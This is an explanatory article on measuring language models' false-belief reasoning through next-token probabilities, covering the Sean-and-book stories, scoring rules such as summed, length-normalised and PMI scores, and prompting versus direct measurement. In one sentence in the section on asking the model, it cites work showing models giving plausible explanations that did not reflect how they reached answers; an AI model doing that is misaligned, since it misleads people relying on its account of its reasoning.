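# What next-token probabilities show about a language model's reasoning about other people

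## What does it mean to read a model's view of another mind from its word probabilities?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives every possible next word a probability. Chatbots use such programs to write one word at a time. Researchers in psychology and computer science also compare these probabilities to find out whether a model keeps track of what the people in a story believe. A researcher writes a story in which a character is wrong about something, stops just before the word that would reveal the character's belief, and checks which of two words the model gives the higher probability. The two words are called candidate continuations, and the procedure is called probability scoring.

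A much-used set of such stories comes from Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* In one of them Sean finishes reading, puts his book in a box and takes a sweater out of a basket. Anna comes into the room. Sean goes off to the kitchen for some food, and in his absence Anna takes the book out of the box and puts it in the basket. Then Sean returns, wanting to read on. The text then stops in the middle of one of two sentences:

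- "Sean thinks the book is in the" (the explicit version, which mentions his belief)
- "Sean goes to get the book from the" (the implicit version, which leaves the belief for the reader to work out)

Anyone who has followed the story will finish either sentence with "box", because Sean did not see the book go into the basket. The experimenters look up the probabilities of "box" and "basket". The box is the Start location, where the book was at first, and the basket is the End location, where it is now.

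Without the sweater, the story would mention the box twice and the basket once, and a model might give "box" a higher probability simply because the word had appeared more often. Trott and colleagues wrote 12 scenarios in 16 versions each, 192 passages in all, and mentioned each location exactly twice in every passage. The versions differ in the final sentence (the knowledge cue), which location is mentioned first, which is mentioned last, and whether Sean sees the move (his knowledge state).

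### From a story to a number

Before a model processes the story, software splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Lecture notes from the University of Washington describe the usual way to build the vocabulary, which is to start with small units and repeatedly merge the pairs that most often occur together. Common words tend to end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces.

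The model then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. LMU's *Introduction to Large Language Models* writes this as P(wₙ | w₁, w₂, … wₙ₋₁), where the bar means "given". In Sean's case, the tokens after the bar are the whole story plus the unfinished sentence, and wₙ is "box" or "basket". The experiment depends on the probability being conditional on all the earlier text. If Sean leaves the room one sentence later, the probability of "box" should drop, even though the final words of the passage stay the same.

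When a model writes a free-form answer, software picks a token from this set of probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the model again and repeats the process. Probability scoring uses the probabilities themselves, without picking a token.

Researchers mostly work with the logarithm of the probability. Since a probability is never above 1, its logarithm is never above 0, and the closer it is to 0 the likelier the token. Logarithms turn products into sums, which helps when a location takes up more than one token, and they turn ratios into differences. The standard score is such a difference:

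log-odds = log p(Start) − log p(End)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "box" a probability of 0.30 and "basket" 0.10. The natural logarithms are about −1.2 and −2.3, and the difference between them, about 1.1, is the log-odds, which corresponds to a ratio of three to one. A score of 0 would mean that the two words were equally likely, and a negative score would mean that "basket" was more likely. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) uses base 2 logarithms, which would give a score of about 1.6 for the same two probabilities. The sign is the same in either base, but the sizes of scores from different papers are comparable only if the bases match.

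The two probabilities in the example add up to 0.40. The other 0.60 is spread across every other token in the vocabulary, such as "kitchen" or "living", and is left out of the log-odds. Probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001 would also give log-odds of 1.1, even though both words would then be very unlikely. This hardly mattered for GPT-3, the OpenAI model in the 2022 experiment. When Trott and colleagues instead took the most likely word from the whole vocabulary, accuracy changed by about one percentage point. The difference could be larger in other cases.

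The models in these experiments differ in their training. A base model has learned only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests. A reasoning model has been trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Finishing Sean's sentence is close to what a base model does throughout training, whereas a reasoning model would normally write a good deal of text before naming a location. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models, some base and some instruction-tuned, on the same 192 passages.

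### Why Sean has to be wrong

Stories like Sean's go back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind, meaning that it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because whoever infers them can use them to predict behaviour. Their chimpanzee, Sarah, watched videotapes of a man facing problems, such as bananas hanging out of reach, and then chose between photographs, one of which showed the solution. In the first series she chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials.

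Predicting what someone will do is weaker evidence of reasoning about beliefs than it seems, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators on the chimpanzee paper pointed out. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) gives the example of someone looking for food when there is chocolate in the basket. An observer can expect that person to try the basket merely because the chocolate is there, without considering anyone's beliefs. A better test needs a person whose belief differs from the facts, so that the two predict different actions.

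The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built that test, known as the false-belief task, for children in 1983. A character puts an object in one place, someone moves it while the character is out, and the child has to point to where the character will look. The paper's abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, gives the results for two such sketches. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place both times, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. The four- to six-year-olds who went wrong had forgotten the object's first location in only about a fifth of cases, so forgetting was not the main cause of their errors. The book story is a written version of this task with the last word missing.

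Theory of mind includes more than understanding false beliefs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also lists understanding that people want different things, may simply not know something, and can hide what they feel. The book story tests none of these, so a perfect score on the 192 passages would be evidence about only one part of the ability, in one kind of plot.

A program that always gives the Start location the higher probability would get every false-belief story right without taking account of what Sean believes. Trott and colleagues therefore wrote a true-belief version of each story, in which Sean watches Anna move the book, then goes to the kitchen and comes back. The people, the furniture and the trip to the kitchen are the same, but now the right word is "basket". True-belief stories are no better as a test by themselves. Sean has the same information as the reader, as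 Rivière and colleagues point out, so a program can get them right by naming the place where the book is. A test therefore needs both versions of each story to rule out both shortcuts.

In research with children, the control mostly has a different purpose. According to *Children's difficulty with true belief tasks* (Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy, 2017), it is used to show that a three-year-old who fails the false-belief story can at least follow a story with the same structure. This guards against failing a child unfairly, but with language models an undeserved pass is at least as much of a concern.

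With two versions of a story, a model can be scored in two ways. Suppose the model from the earlier example, with log-odds of 1.1 on the false-belief story, gives "box" 0.24 and "basket" 0.16 on the true-belief story. The log-odds are now about 0.4. They have fallen, as they should when Sean has seen the move, but they are still positive, so the model still favors "box", which is wrong in this version. Trott and colleagues report both sensitivity, which is whether the log-odds shift with what the character knows, and accuracy, which is how often the likelier location is the right one. A model can be clearly sensitive to beliefs and still get a large share of the stories wrong.

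### The probability, the ability and the computation

Three different claims are easy to confuse here. "The model gave 'box' the higher probability" is about a measurement, which anyone with access to the model can repeat. "The model understands that Sean is mistaken" is about the ability that the measurement is meant to test, which is attributing beliefs to others and using them to predict what they will do, both in this story and in very different ones. "The model works out Sean's belief the way a person would" is about the computation that the network performs to get from the text to the probability.

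The measurement can overstate or understate the ability. Bloom and German note that, besides thinking about beliefs, a child must follow two characters, remember two locations, see that Sally (who has Sean's role in the best-known version) could not have watched the switch, and understand that the question is where she will look, not where she should. Such difficulties, unrelated to the ability being tested, are called task demands, and they can make a capable child or model fail.

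A model can also succeed for the wrong reason. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, imagine a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model may give "kitchen" the higher probability just because forks are usually in kitchens. The true-belief version, in which Anne watches the move, would expose that shortcut because "kitchen" would still be more likely.

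Other shortcuts get past the control. Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy discuss a proposal that children between four and six follow a cruder rule than belief reasoning: whoever saw everything gets things right, and whoever missed something gets them wrong. This rule gives the correct answer to both versions of the book story. It breaks down only in an odder plot, where someone takes the object out while the character is away and then puts it back in the same place. The character missed something and is right all the same. Here is how four fixed rules would fare:

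| Rule | Sean is away during the move | Sean watches the move | Object taken out and put back while the character is away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the place where the object started | right | wrong | right |
| Name the place where the object is now | wrong | right | right |
| Whoever missed something is mistaken | right | right | wrong |
| Work out what the character believes | right | right | right |

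The proposal has not explained children's answers well. Children aged four to six fail the put-back story, but they also failed true-belief stories in which the character had missed nothing. In Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy's last experiment, the difficulty disappeared once they removed what made the questions confusing. These results don't rule out the cruder rule in a language model, which may have learned it from its training text regardless of what children do.

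Even if a model gets all three columns right, people may disagree about whether it has a theory of mind. Hu and colleagues think much of this disagreement comes from people meaning different things by the term. Some mean that the model's answers match people's answers, and others mean that it reaches them by the same kind of computation. In one of their examples, a program that looks up products in a stored table gives the same results as one that multiplies, except when a product isn't in the table. Their other example is a robot whose only instruction is to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. It would pass the mirror test, which psychologists use to find out whether an animal recognises its own reflection, without recognising anything. Hu and colleagues want tests to target the computation. That is a choice about what "theory of mind" should mean, and someone who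 cares only about what a model can reliably do may reasonably reject it.

Researchers can study the computation directly by examining the model's internals. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) did this and reports components that track any divergence between a representation and the present state of the world. Probability scoring instead yields one number per story, and the question is what researchers can infer from that number about the ability and what, if anything, about the computation. The bottom two rules in the table agree on both versions of the book story, so no log-odds from those two versions, however large, could show which of the two rules a model had followed.

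## How is a candidate continuation scored, and how can the scoring rule change the result?

Sean's log-odds are easy to compute if "box" and "basket" are one token each, because each location then has a single probability. If the story has a "laundry basket" instead, the researcher has to compare one token with two. Several reasonable scoring rules can do this, and they don't always rank the same location first.

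### The procedure

The researcher first fixes the context, which is all the text before the candidate. Even a space at the end matters, because in GPT models and many others, a token that starts a word includes the space before it. " box" and "box" are therefore different tokens with different probabilities. If the context ends in "the", the space belongs to the candidate, as in " box". Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, uses leading spaces for this reason, keeps the format constant and tries several response formats as a check.

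*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) retells the original false-belief story, in which a boy's chocolate is moved from a blue cupboard to a green one. "Blue cupboard" and "green cupboard" make a good pair of candidate continuations. Since "cupboard" is nearly certain after either colour, the comparison depends almost entirely on the probabilities of "blue" and "green". A pair such as "kitchen cupboard" and "kitchen drawer" needs more care, because a researcher who looked only at the first token would find the same probability for both.

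Software then splits each candidate into tokens. Vocabularies differ between models, so the same phrase may take two tokens in one model and three in another. The researcher has to check the token count for every model in the study.

The model runs once for each candidate, on the context followed by that candidate. It computes next-token probabilities at every position, so a single run gives both the probability of "laundry" after the story and the probability of "basket" after the story plus "laundry". If every candidate is a single token, one run on the context alone gives the probabilities of all of them.

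What remains is to combine the token probabilities into one score per candidate and compare the scores. Call the context x and the candidate c, with tokens c₁ to cₙ. The simplest score is the summed log probability:

S(c) = log p(c₁ | x) + log p(c₂ | x, c₁) + … + log p(cₙ | x, c₁, …, cₙ₋₁)

S(c) is the logarithm of the probability that the model would write exactly this phrase next. Three other rules adjust it:

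- mean per token = S(c) / n
- mean per character or byte = S(c) / (number of characters or bytes in c)
- difference from a neutral context = S(c) − log p(c | x₀)

Here x₀ is a short text that the candidate can naturally follow but that leaves out the story, such as "The book is in the". This last score is the pointwise mutual information (PMI). It is positive if the story makes the candidate more likely than it is after x₀ alone.

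Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after Sean's story "box" has a probability of 0.10, "laundry" has 0.08, and "basket" has 0.90 when it follows "laundry". In the neutral context, "box" has 0.20 and "laundry basket" has 0.01.

| Rule | "box" | "laundry basket" | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log probability | −2.30 | −2.63 | "box" |
| Mean per token | −2.30 | −1.32 | "laundry basket" |
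| Mean per character | −0.77 | −0.19 | "laundry basket" |
| Difference from neutral context | −0.69 | 1.97 | "laundry basket" |

If Sean did not see the move to the laundry basket, the model is correct on the story under the first rule and wrong under the other three, even though the model and the story are the same in every row.

### Length bias runs in both directions

Each extra token multiplies a phrase's probability by a number no greater than 1, so a phrase can never be more likely than its first token. "Laundry basket" could not have scored above 0.08, the probability of its first token, however well it fitted the story. The usual complaint about the sum is therefore that it favours short candidates. The sum is still the right score for finding which phrase the model is more likely to write next, because it measures that directly. But a researcher who wants to know which location the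 model treats as the place where Sean will look has a reason to correct for length.

Taking the mean per token can easily overcorrect for length. Once the model has "laundry", the word "basket" is very likely (its log probability is −0.11), so averaging over both roughly halves the phrase's negative log probability, which raises its score. Any candidate whose later tokens are predictable from its first gains in the same way. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports an example from a grammar test in which models had to give the correct form of a verb the higher probability. When the singular form was two tokens long and the plural was a single token, the singular always had the higher mean after the early stages of training, so the mean couldn't measure whether a model knew when to use each form.

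An advantage of dividing by characters or bytes is that the text has the same length for every model, however the model's vocabulary splits it. *TokEval* (2026) points this out for a related measure. (In plain English text a character is one byte, while accented letters take more.) But this rule can go wrong even when both candidates are single tokens and need no length correction. In the earlier example, "box" has probability 0.30 and "basket" 0.10. Per letter, "box" scores −0.401 and "basket" −0.384, so the less likely word scores higher because it has more letters. If the space before each word is counted as a character, "box" scores higher again.

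Dividing a score by the answer's length does not reliably remove the effect of length. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) plotted scores against answer length for HellaSwag, a test in which the model must pick the right continuation of a passage. Longer answers had lower summed scores, as expected, but scores still visibly correlated with length after they were divided by the number of bytes in the answer.

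The PMI rule instead corrects for the fact that some phrases are rare in any context. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) argues for a version that takes the neutral context from the task itself. For the prompt "The bar closed because", the neutral context is "because" alone. The paper found that estimates with no context varied wildly, since models don't train on isolated scraps of text. It also suggests why the mean per token often works well. Tokens in a typical vocabulary are roughly equally common, so the number of tokens in a phrase is a crude guide to its rarity, and dividing by that number does roughly what PMI does.

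The researcher also has to choose the neutral context. For Sean's story it could be "in the", "The book is in the", or the whole story without the move, and each would give different baselines. In the example above, "box" would also score highest under the PMI rule if the baseline for "laundry basket" were 0.15 instead of 0.01.

These biases distort accuracy much more than sensitivity. Suppose that in the true-belief version "box" falls to 0.06 and "laundry" rises to 0.15, while "basket" stays at 0.90 after "laundry". The summed log-odds fall from 0.33 in the false-belief story to −0.81 in the true-belief one, so the model gets both right. Under the PMI rule they fall from −2.67 to −3.81, so the model gets the false-belief story wrong. The drop is 1.14 under both rules because the neutral-context term is the same in both stories and cancels out. The mean per token shrinks the drop to 0.82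 because it halves only the "laundry basket" score. A claim that a model's probabilities depend on what Sean saw is therefore safer than a claim about the share of stories it gets right.

In the 41-model study of the book stories, Trott and colleagues summed the log probabilities of a location's tokens when it had more than one. If a model's vocabulary splits one location into several tokens but not the other, summing lowers the split location's score in every version of the story. This can change the model's accuracy but has less effect on its sensitivity.

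### Several names for one place

Unlike a person choosing from a list, a language model spreads its probability over everything it could write, including answers that aren't on the list. Holtzman and colleagues use the example of a question about what a man should use to submerge himself in water, where "whirlpool bath" is the right option and "puddle" is one of the wrong ones. A model may give a good deal of probability to "bathtub", which is also right but isn't listed, and this leaves less for "whirlpool bath". They call this effect surface form competition. In another of their examples, GPT-3 correctly gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous country in North America, but gave "Canada" the higher probability when they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.".

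In Sean's story, "cardboard box" and "carton" would take probability from "box". A location with many common names will look less likely than one with a single name, regardless of how the model interprets the plot.

To test how much this competition matters, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in COPA, a test in which the model chooses between two causes or two effects. Instead of scoring "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because", they scored "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". The scored text is the same for both options, so its length and wording can't favor either one, and the sum, the mean and PMI all pick the same answer. From this they conclude that competition was the main thing limiting the plain sum's accuracy. Their figures for the largest GPT-3 model don't support that very well. The sum got 85.2% of the original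 questions right and 83.6% of the reversed ones, so removing the competition didn't improve its accuracy, although this may be because the reversed sentences read less naturally.

Comparing the true-belief and false-belief versions of Sean's story is partly protected in the same way, because it compares the probability of "box" in two contexts. The protection is incomplete because changing the story could also change how the model divides its probability between "box" and "carton".

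*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) notes that competition among synonyms cannot change the result if the total probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. If "box" has a probability of 0.70 and "basket" 0.20, the remaining 0.10 is too small to close the gap of 0.50, even if all of it belongs to synonyms of "basket". If the probabilities are instead 0.30 and 0.10, the remaining 0.60 is larger than the gap of 0.20, so competition could change the result, and the researcher has to check which other words hold the 0.60.

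A direct remedy is to add up the probabilities of equivalent answers. Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, did this in a study of nested mental states, such as what one character thinks another believes a third one knows. The models had to judge statements about seven short stories as true or false. "True", "true" and "TRUE" are different tokens, so Street and colleagues pooled them:

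P(true) = [p(True) + p(true) + p(TRUE)] / [p(True) + p(true) + p(TRUE) + p(False) + p(false) + p(FALSE)]

They counted the model's answer as "true" if this came to more than one half. The probabilities have to be added before taking a logarithm, because adding their logarithms would multiply them. Pooling made little difference here. Over 560 trials per model, it gave the same answer as taking the single most likely candidate in 99% or 100% of cases for four of the five models. For GPT-3.5, the two methods agreed in 95% of cases, and pooling gave 323 correct answers instead of 317.

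It is easy to decide whether two words count as the same answer when they differ only in capital letters. Street and colleagues also collected probabilities for "Yes" and "No" but excluded them, reasoning that neither is a valid answer to a true-or-false question. Answers that name locations are harder to judge. "Carton" plainly means the box, but "container" could mean either place.

Pooling also doesn't correct a model's general bias towards one answer. LaMDA, a Google model in the same study, favoured "true" for every statement and so got exactly half of them right. The PMI rule is meant to correct that kind of bias.

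### Where a word ends

A token that spells a whole word can also be the start of a longer one. "Basket" begins "basketball", so the token "basket" gets some of its probability from texts about sport. Pimentel and Meister (2024) showed in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* that many studies in linguistics had overlooked this. The error affects models whose tokens mark where a word begins, including the GPT models, Pythia and Mistral, because the token "basket" doesn't show whether the word has ended. That becomes clear only when the next token starts a new word.

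Their correction multiplies the usual product of token probabilities by a fraction:

p(word | x) = p(tokens of the word | x) × B(x, word) / B(x)

B(x, word) is the probability that the token after the word begins a new word or that the text ends there. B(x) is the same probability measured right after the context, and it corrects for the chance that the context's last word is unfinished ("the" could turn into "theatre"). If "basket" has a probability of 0.10 and there is a 3% chance that the next token continues the word, multiplying by B(x, word) in the numerator lowers the probability to 0.097. The denominator, B(x), is the same for both candidates, so it cancels out of the log-odds.

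Sean's sentences end with the location, so the most likely token after "box" is probably a full stop, which has no space in front of it. Pimentel and Meister let the researcher decide whether only tokens with a leading space start a new word or whether punctuation does too. If only tokens with a leading space count, the correction would leave out the probability of a full stop, the most natural way for the sentence to end, and the amount left out could differ between "box" and "basket".

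They repeated two earlier analyses, one of reading times and one of word lengths, and found that the correction had small but statistically significant effects on the numbers and did not change the conclusions. The correction should hardly matter for a pair like "box" and "basket" in a story about a book. It would matter more for a location like "car", because "carton" and "cart" also begin with those letters. Kouwenhoven and colleagues applied the correction to the same 192 passages that Trott and colleagues used. The two studies also cover different models and analyse them differently, so a disagreement between their results could not be attributed to the correction.

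### When neither candidate is likely

Log-odds don't depend on how likely the candidates are in absolute terms, and nor does any score that divides by the candidates' total. Under the pooled formula, for example, the first candidate gets 75% whether the two have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 or 0.003 and 0.001. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, distinguish relative from absolute probability. Their conditional answer probability is the correct option's share among the options, and their answer probability is its probability among everything the model could write. After division by length or subtraction of a baseline, neither is a real probability, and under PMI the answer probability can exceed 1.

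The log-odds don't depend on the absolute size of the two probabilities, which some researchers see as an advantage. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, argue that comparing fixed options can reveal distinctions in a model's probabilities that would never show up in the text it writes, because every option is too unlikely. That is a fair argument for using the comparison to test whether the model has picked up the distinction at all, but a weaker one for using it to predict what the model would do with it. When the two options have probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001, the other 99.6% is on something else, and the log-odds don't show whether that is a synonym for the box, a remark about the sweater or a sentence in which Sean gives up on the book. A low total is a reason to look at the most likely tokens before interpreting the ratio.

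### How far results move between rules

Holtzman and colleagues ran GPT-3 on a range of multiple-choice tests and scored the same model outputs by different rules. These are some of the results for the largest version, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), in percent correct:

| Test | Sum | Mean per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continue a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
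| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| TREC (classify a question) | 47.2 | 25.4 | 58.4 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |

The rules' scores differ by up to 33 points on TREC, and each rule comes first on at least one dataset. With this model, PMI won or tied for first on 62.5% of all the datasets. It may have failed on HellaSwag because the wrong endings there are machine-written and often odd in themselves. PMI subtracts how likely an ending is on its own, which also removes that clue that an ending is wrong.

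None of these tests is about beliefs. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to Sean's story, with questions about what people mean by what they say. It covers seven phenomena, including irony, deceit and indirect requests, with 20 to 40 items each. It tests four models with five methods: letting the model write an answer, scoring the full text of each option, scoring only a label such as "A" or "B", having the model rate each option, and comparing the numerical representations of question and answer. The full-text method was tried with summed scores, length-corrected scores and scores corrected for a neutral context.

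Scoring labels worked best for three of the four models, and having the model write its answer worked slightly better for the fourth. With text-davinci-002, the version of GPT-3 used in the original experiment on Sean's story, writing, full-text scoring and label scoring each did best on some phenomena. The researchers interpreted the results as showing that the choice of method mattered more for the weaker models. This complicates research on when an ability first appears, because that research has to rely on small models and early stages of training.

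In newer tests, no single way of correcting for length has been consistently best. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) reports that dividing by characters often beat dividing by tokens on HellaSwag and on PIQA, another test of common sense, but that dividing by tokens often did better for models trained by a different method. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a set of tests in Italian, reports that correcting for byte length lowered the results of most models when the answers differed only slightly in length.

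Qian and colleagues made the most systematic comparison, with 26 small models in four languages and three larger ones. They had no right answers about which rule is best, so they checked whether scores rise steadily during training, clearly exceed chance and rank the models consistently. Dividing by characters beat the alternatives in only 55% of comparisons between otherwise identical set-ups. PMI was the best of the three options at separating small models from chance, with 66%, and the worst at showing steady progress, with 18%. In the larger models, its figure for separation from chance fell to 17%. In their most striking example, the ranking of six Norwegian models is largely reversed between two set-ups. But those set-ups differ in five ways, including the scoring rule, so the example shows the combined effect of several small decisions. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a set-up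 can pass all three checks and still measure something narrow.

The scoring rule sometimes makes little difference. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that well-known but wrong answers drew models away from the right one, whether answers were scored by their label or by their full text. A result that holds under both rules deserves more trust than one that appears under only one.

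Researchers often choose a scoring rule by custom. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses the plain sum for a grammar test, division by characters for five other tests and PMI for three more. Hu and Frank use sums for number puzzles and means for word problems, because answers such as "$10.00" and "$1.50" differ in length. Either practice is fine if the reasons come before the results. Choosing whichever rule gives the highest accuracy may be defensible for finding the most a model can do, but in a test of whether a model attributes beliefs it means choosing the conclusion. Tsvilodub and colleagues warn that this freedom can produce overstated findings even when nobody intends to mislead, and they suggest that researchers register their analysis in advance.

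### What a study should report

Readers can't judge how scoring affected the result from an accuracy figure alone. A study should give the exact context, the candidates and their token counts in every model, the scoring rule, the neutral context if it uses one, and whether it corrects for word boundaries. It should also report the candidates' total probability and list any words it pools. It should publish the log probability of every candidate token in every story, which takes no extra work and lets anyone recompute the sum and the means. Only PMI and the word-boundary correction need further numbers.

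Using candidates that are single tokens in every model tested avoids much of this problem. The sum and the mean per token are then equal, and there is no reason to divide by the number of letters. If single tokens aren't possible, the next best option is to use candidates of equal length. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), which tests whether models can identify the numerical precision they are running at, gives all its options the same format and number of tokens, then uses the sum.

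Two words of equal length can still differ in how common they are. On SST-2, where the model labels film reviews as positive or negative, Holtzman and colleagues got 54.5% accuracy from a mid-sized GPT-3 with both the sum and the mean, and 80.0% with PMI. The difference arose because the model favoured one label regardless of the review, not because of length.

For stories like Sean's, researchers can cancel out a model's preference for one container word without using a neutral context. They write each story twice and swap the containers, so that the book starts in the box in one version and in the basket in the other. If the model has a standing preference for "box" that adds an amount b to its log probability, the log-odds for the Start location are too high by b in the first version and too low by b in the second, so averaging the two removes the bias. The 192 passages don't include this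 swap, and the book starts in the same container in all 16 versions of its story. Half of those versions are true-belief stories, so a preference for "box" helps the model in one half and hurts it in the other, without changing the difference in log-odds between the halves. The preference can still make a model look good at false beliefs and bad at true ones, or the reverse, just because "box" is the more common word.

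## Why measure probabilities instead of asking the model?

To compare the probabilities of "box" and "basket", a researcher only needs the model to predict the next word of an unfinished sentence. Asking the model where Sean thinks the book is would also test skills unrelated to Sean's beliefs. The model would have to treat the last line as a question, reply with a place instead of a comment on the story, and use the format the experimenter expects, such as "A" or "B". A base model has no special training in any of this and may follow the question with three more, as a school worksheet would.

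Probabilities are also graded. The reply "box" looks the same whether the model gave that word a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, but the log-odds differ. Katz applies the same idea to rating scales, scoring every point from 1 to 5 and treating an even spread of probability as a sign of uncertainty. Katz still considers it an open question how far the gap between two options can measure confidence.

Asking the model also introduces sampling noise. Software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so if "box" has probability p, an estimate from n replies has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.30 and 100 replies, that is about 0.05, which is good enough for many purposes. But if "box" has a probability of 0.003 and "basket" 0.001, a thousand replies would contain about three of one and one of the other, too few to compare them reliably. Reading the probabilities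 gives both numbers from a single run.

Katz also argues that written answers may come with explanations made up afterwards, citing work by Turpin and colleagues in which models gave plausible reasons that did not reflect how they had reached their answers. This is the weakest part of the case, because a researcher can ask for a one-word answer or ignore the explanation, and measuring log-odds doesn't explain the model's answer either.

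### "The keys to the cabinet"

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, made the first systematic comparison between measuring a model's probabilities and asking it questions. Their opening example is the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can give a model this phrase and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. "Are" should be more likely because the subject is "keys", even though the singular "cabinet" comes right before the verb. The researcher can also quote the phrase as the start of a sentence, ask "What word is most likely to come next?" and compare the probabilities of the same two words as the answer. A model that handled the question perfectly would give each word the same probability with both methods, but its design doesn't guarantee this.

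Hu and Levy call asking the model a metalinguistic approach, because the question calls for a judgement about language. They tried three versions: a short question just before the text, an instruction addressed to "a helpful writing assistant", and a longer version with the question between the text and the answer. In all three they measured probabilities, either of the missing word or of answers such as "Yes" and "No". The experiments therefore separate the effect of asking a question from the effect of sampling a reply.

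They ran four experiments on six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family (80 million to 3 billion parameters) and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5:

| Task | Material | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news openings | Probability of the actual word |
| Compare two words | 395 pairs, such as an archer releasing an "arrow" or an "interview" | Plausible word scores higher |
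| Judge one sentence at a time | 735 pairs, one grammatical and one not | Grammatical sentence comes out better |
| Compare two sentences | The same 735 pairs | Grammatical sentence comes out better |

Direct measurement nearly always gave the best results. The exceptions included the smallest Flan-T5 model, which predicted last words best when it had the instruction, and the two GPT-3.5 models, which did relatively well with the longest question when comparing words. Questions worked better when the model saw both sentences of a pair together. The correlation between the two approaches weakened as the task and the wording moved further from plain next-word prediction. In a small Mandarin trial where GPT-3.5 compared sentences, however, the questions got 80% right and direct measurement got 60%. Hu and Levy suggest that a model optimised for English may have benefited from the extra Chinese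 text in the question.

The direct method's advantage in the first task is unsurprising because these models learned to predict the next word. The grammar results are better evidence. But "Where does Sean think the book is?" asks about a person rather than about language, and ordinary text is full of such questions and their answers. Both this kind of question and a metalinguistic one require the model to interpret a request and reply in the right form, but only the metalinguistic one also requires it to report how likely words are. Hu and Levy's results may therefore overstate how much asking a question would hurt a model's performance on Sean's story.

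Their main conclusion is that a wrong answer to a question does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge. They connect this to the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what speakers know of their language, and performance, how they use it on a particular occasion. They suggest that the probabilities a language model gives to sentences correspond to competence, and its responses to questions correspond to performance.

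The linguist Roni Katzir argued against distinguishing competence from performance in language models. People who stumble over a long sentence can often recover if they have more time. But a network computes the same probabilities from the same text no matter how long it is given, so Katzir considers its mistakes to be mistakes of competence. Hu and Levy reply that a model's errors sometimes disappear when the prompt includes examples or the model writes out its reasoning first.

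A model's answer to a question also comes from next-token probabilities, so there is no mathematical reason to treat measured probabilities as competence and answers as performance. Any reason has to come from the ability being tested. The distinction makes sense for grammar, because giving grammatical sentences a higher probability is close to the ability itself. It is not justified for theory of mind, because answering a question about Sean's belief uses that ability as much as finishing a sentence about him does.

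### Why small models lose most

Hu and Frank took the idea of task demands from child psychology and asked whether these demands hurt weaker models more than stronger ones. Turning sums into word problems adds a task demand because it requires skills other than arithmetic. A test without that demand can still be hard if the numbers are large. Task demands can hide a child's ability for a long time. For example, infants of six to nine months look towards objects that someone names, well before they can say the words. Hu and Frank mention children's theory of mind as one of the abilities at stake in debates about task demands, but none of their four tasks involves beliefs.

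Two of the tasks compared production, where the model writes the answer, with forced choice, where the researcher compares the probabilities of fixed options. One task was to continue patterns of digits, and the other was to answer trick questions. For example, if a coat and a chair cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, how much does the coat cost? The tempting answer is $3, but the right one is $1.50. The other two tasks compared asking the model questions with measuring its probabilities directly, as Hu and Levy had done, using the last words of passages and pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

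Across 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the low-demand method's advantage shrank as models grew. The effect was statistically significant for digit patterns (p = 0.009), last words (p = 0.005) and, barely, grammar (p = 0.046). It was not significant for the trick questions, and the Pythia models mostly didn't show it. Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during training. On digit patterns and last words, the low-demand method showed good performance earlier. For last words, the low-demand score soon levelled off while the score with a question kept rising. The gap may have narrowed partly because the low-demand score had little room left to improve.

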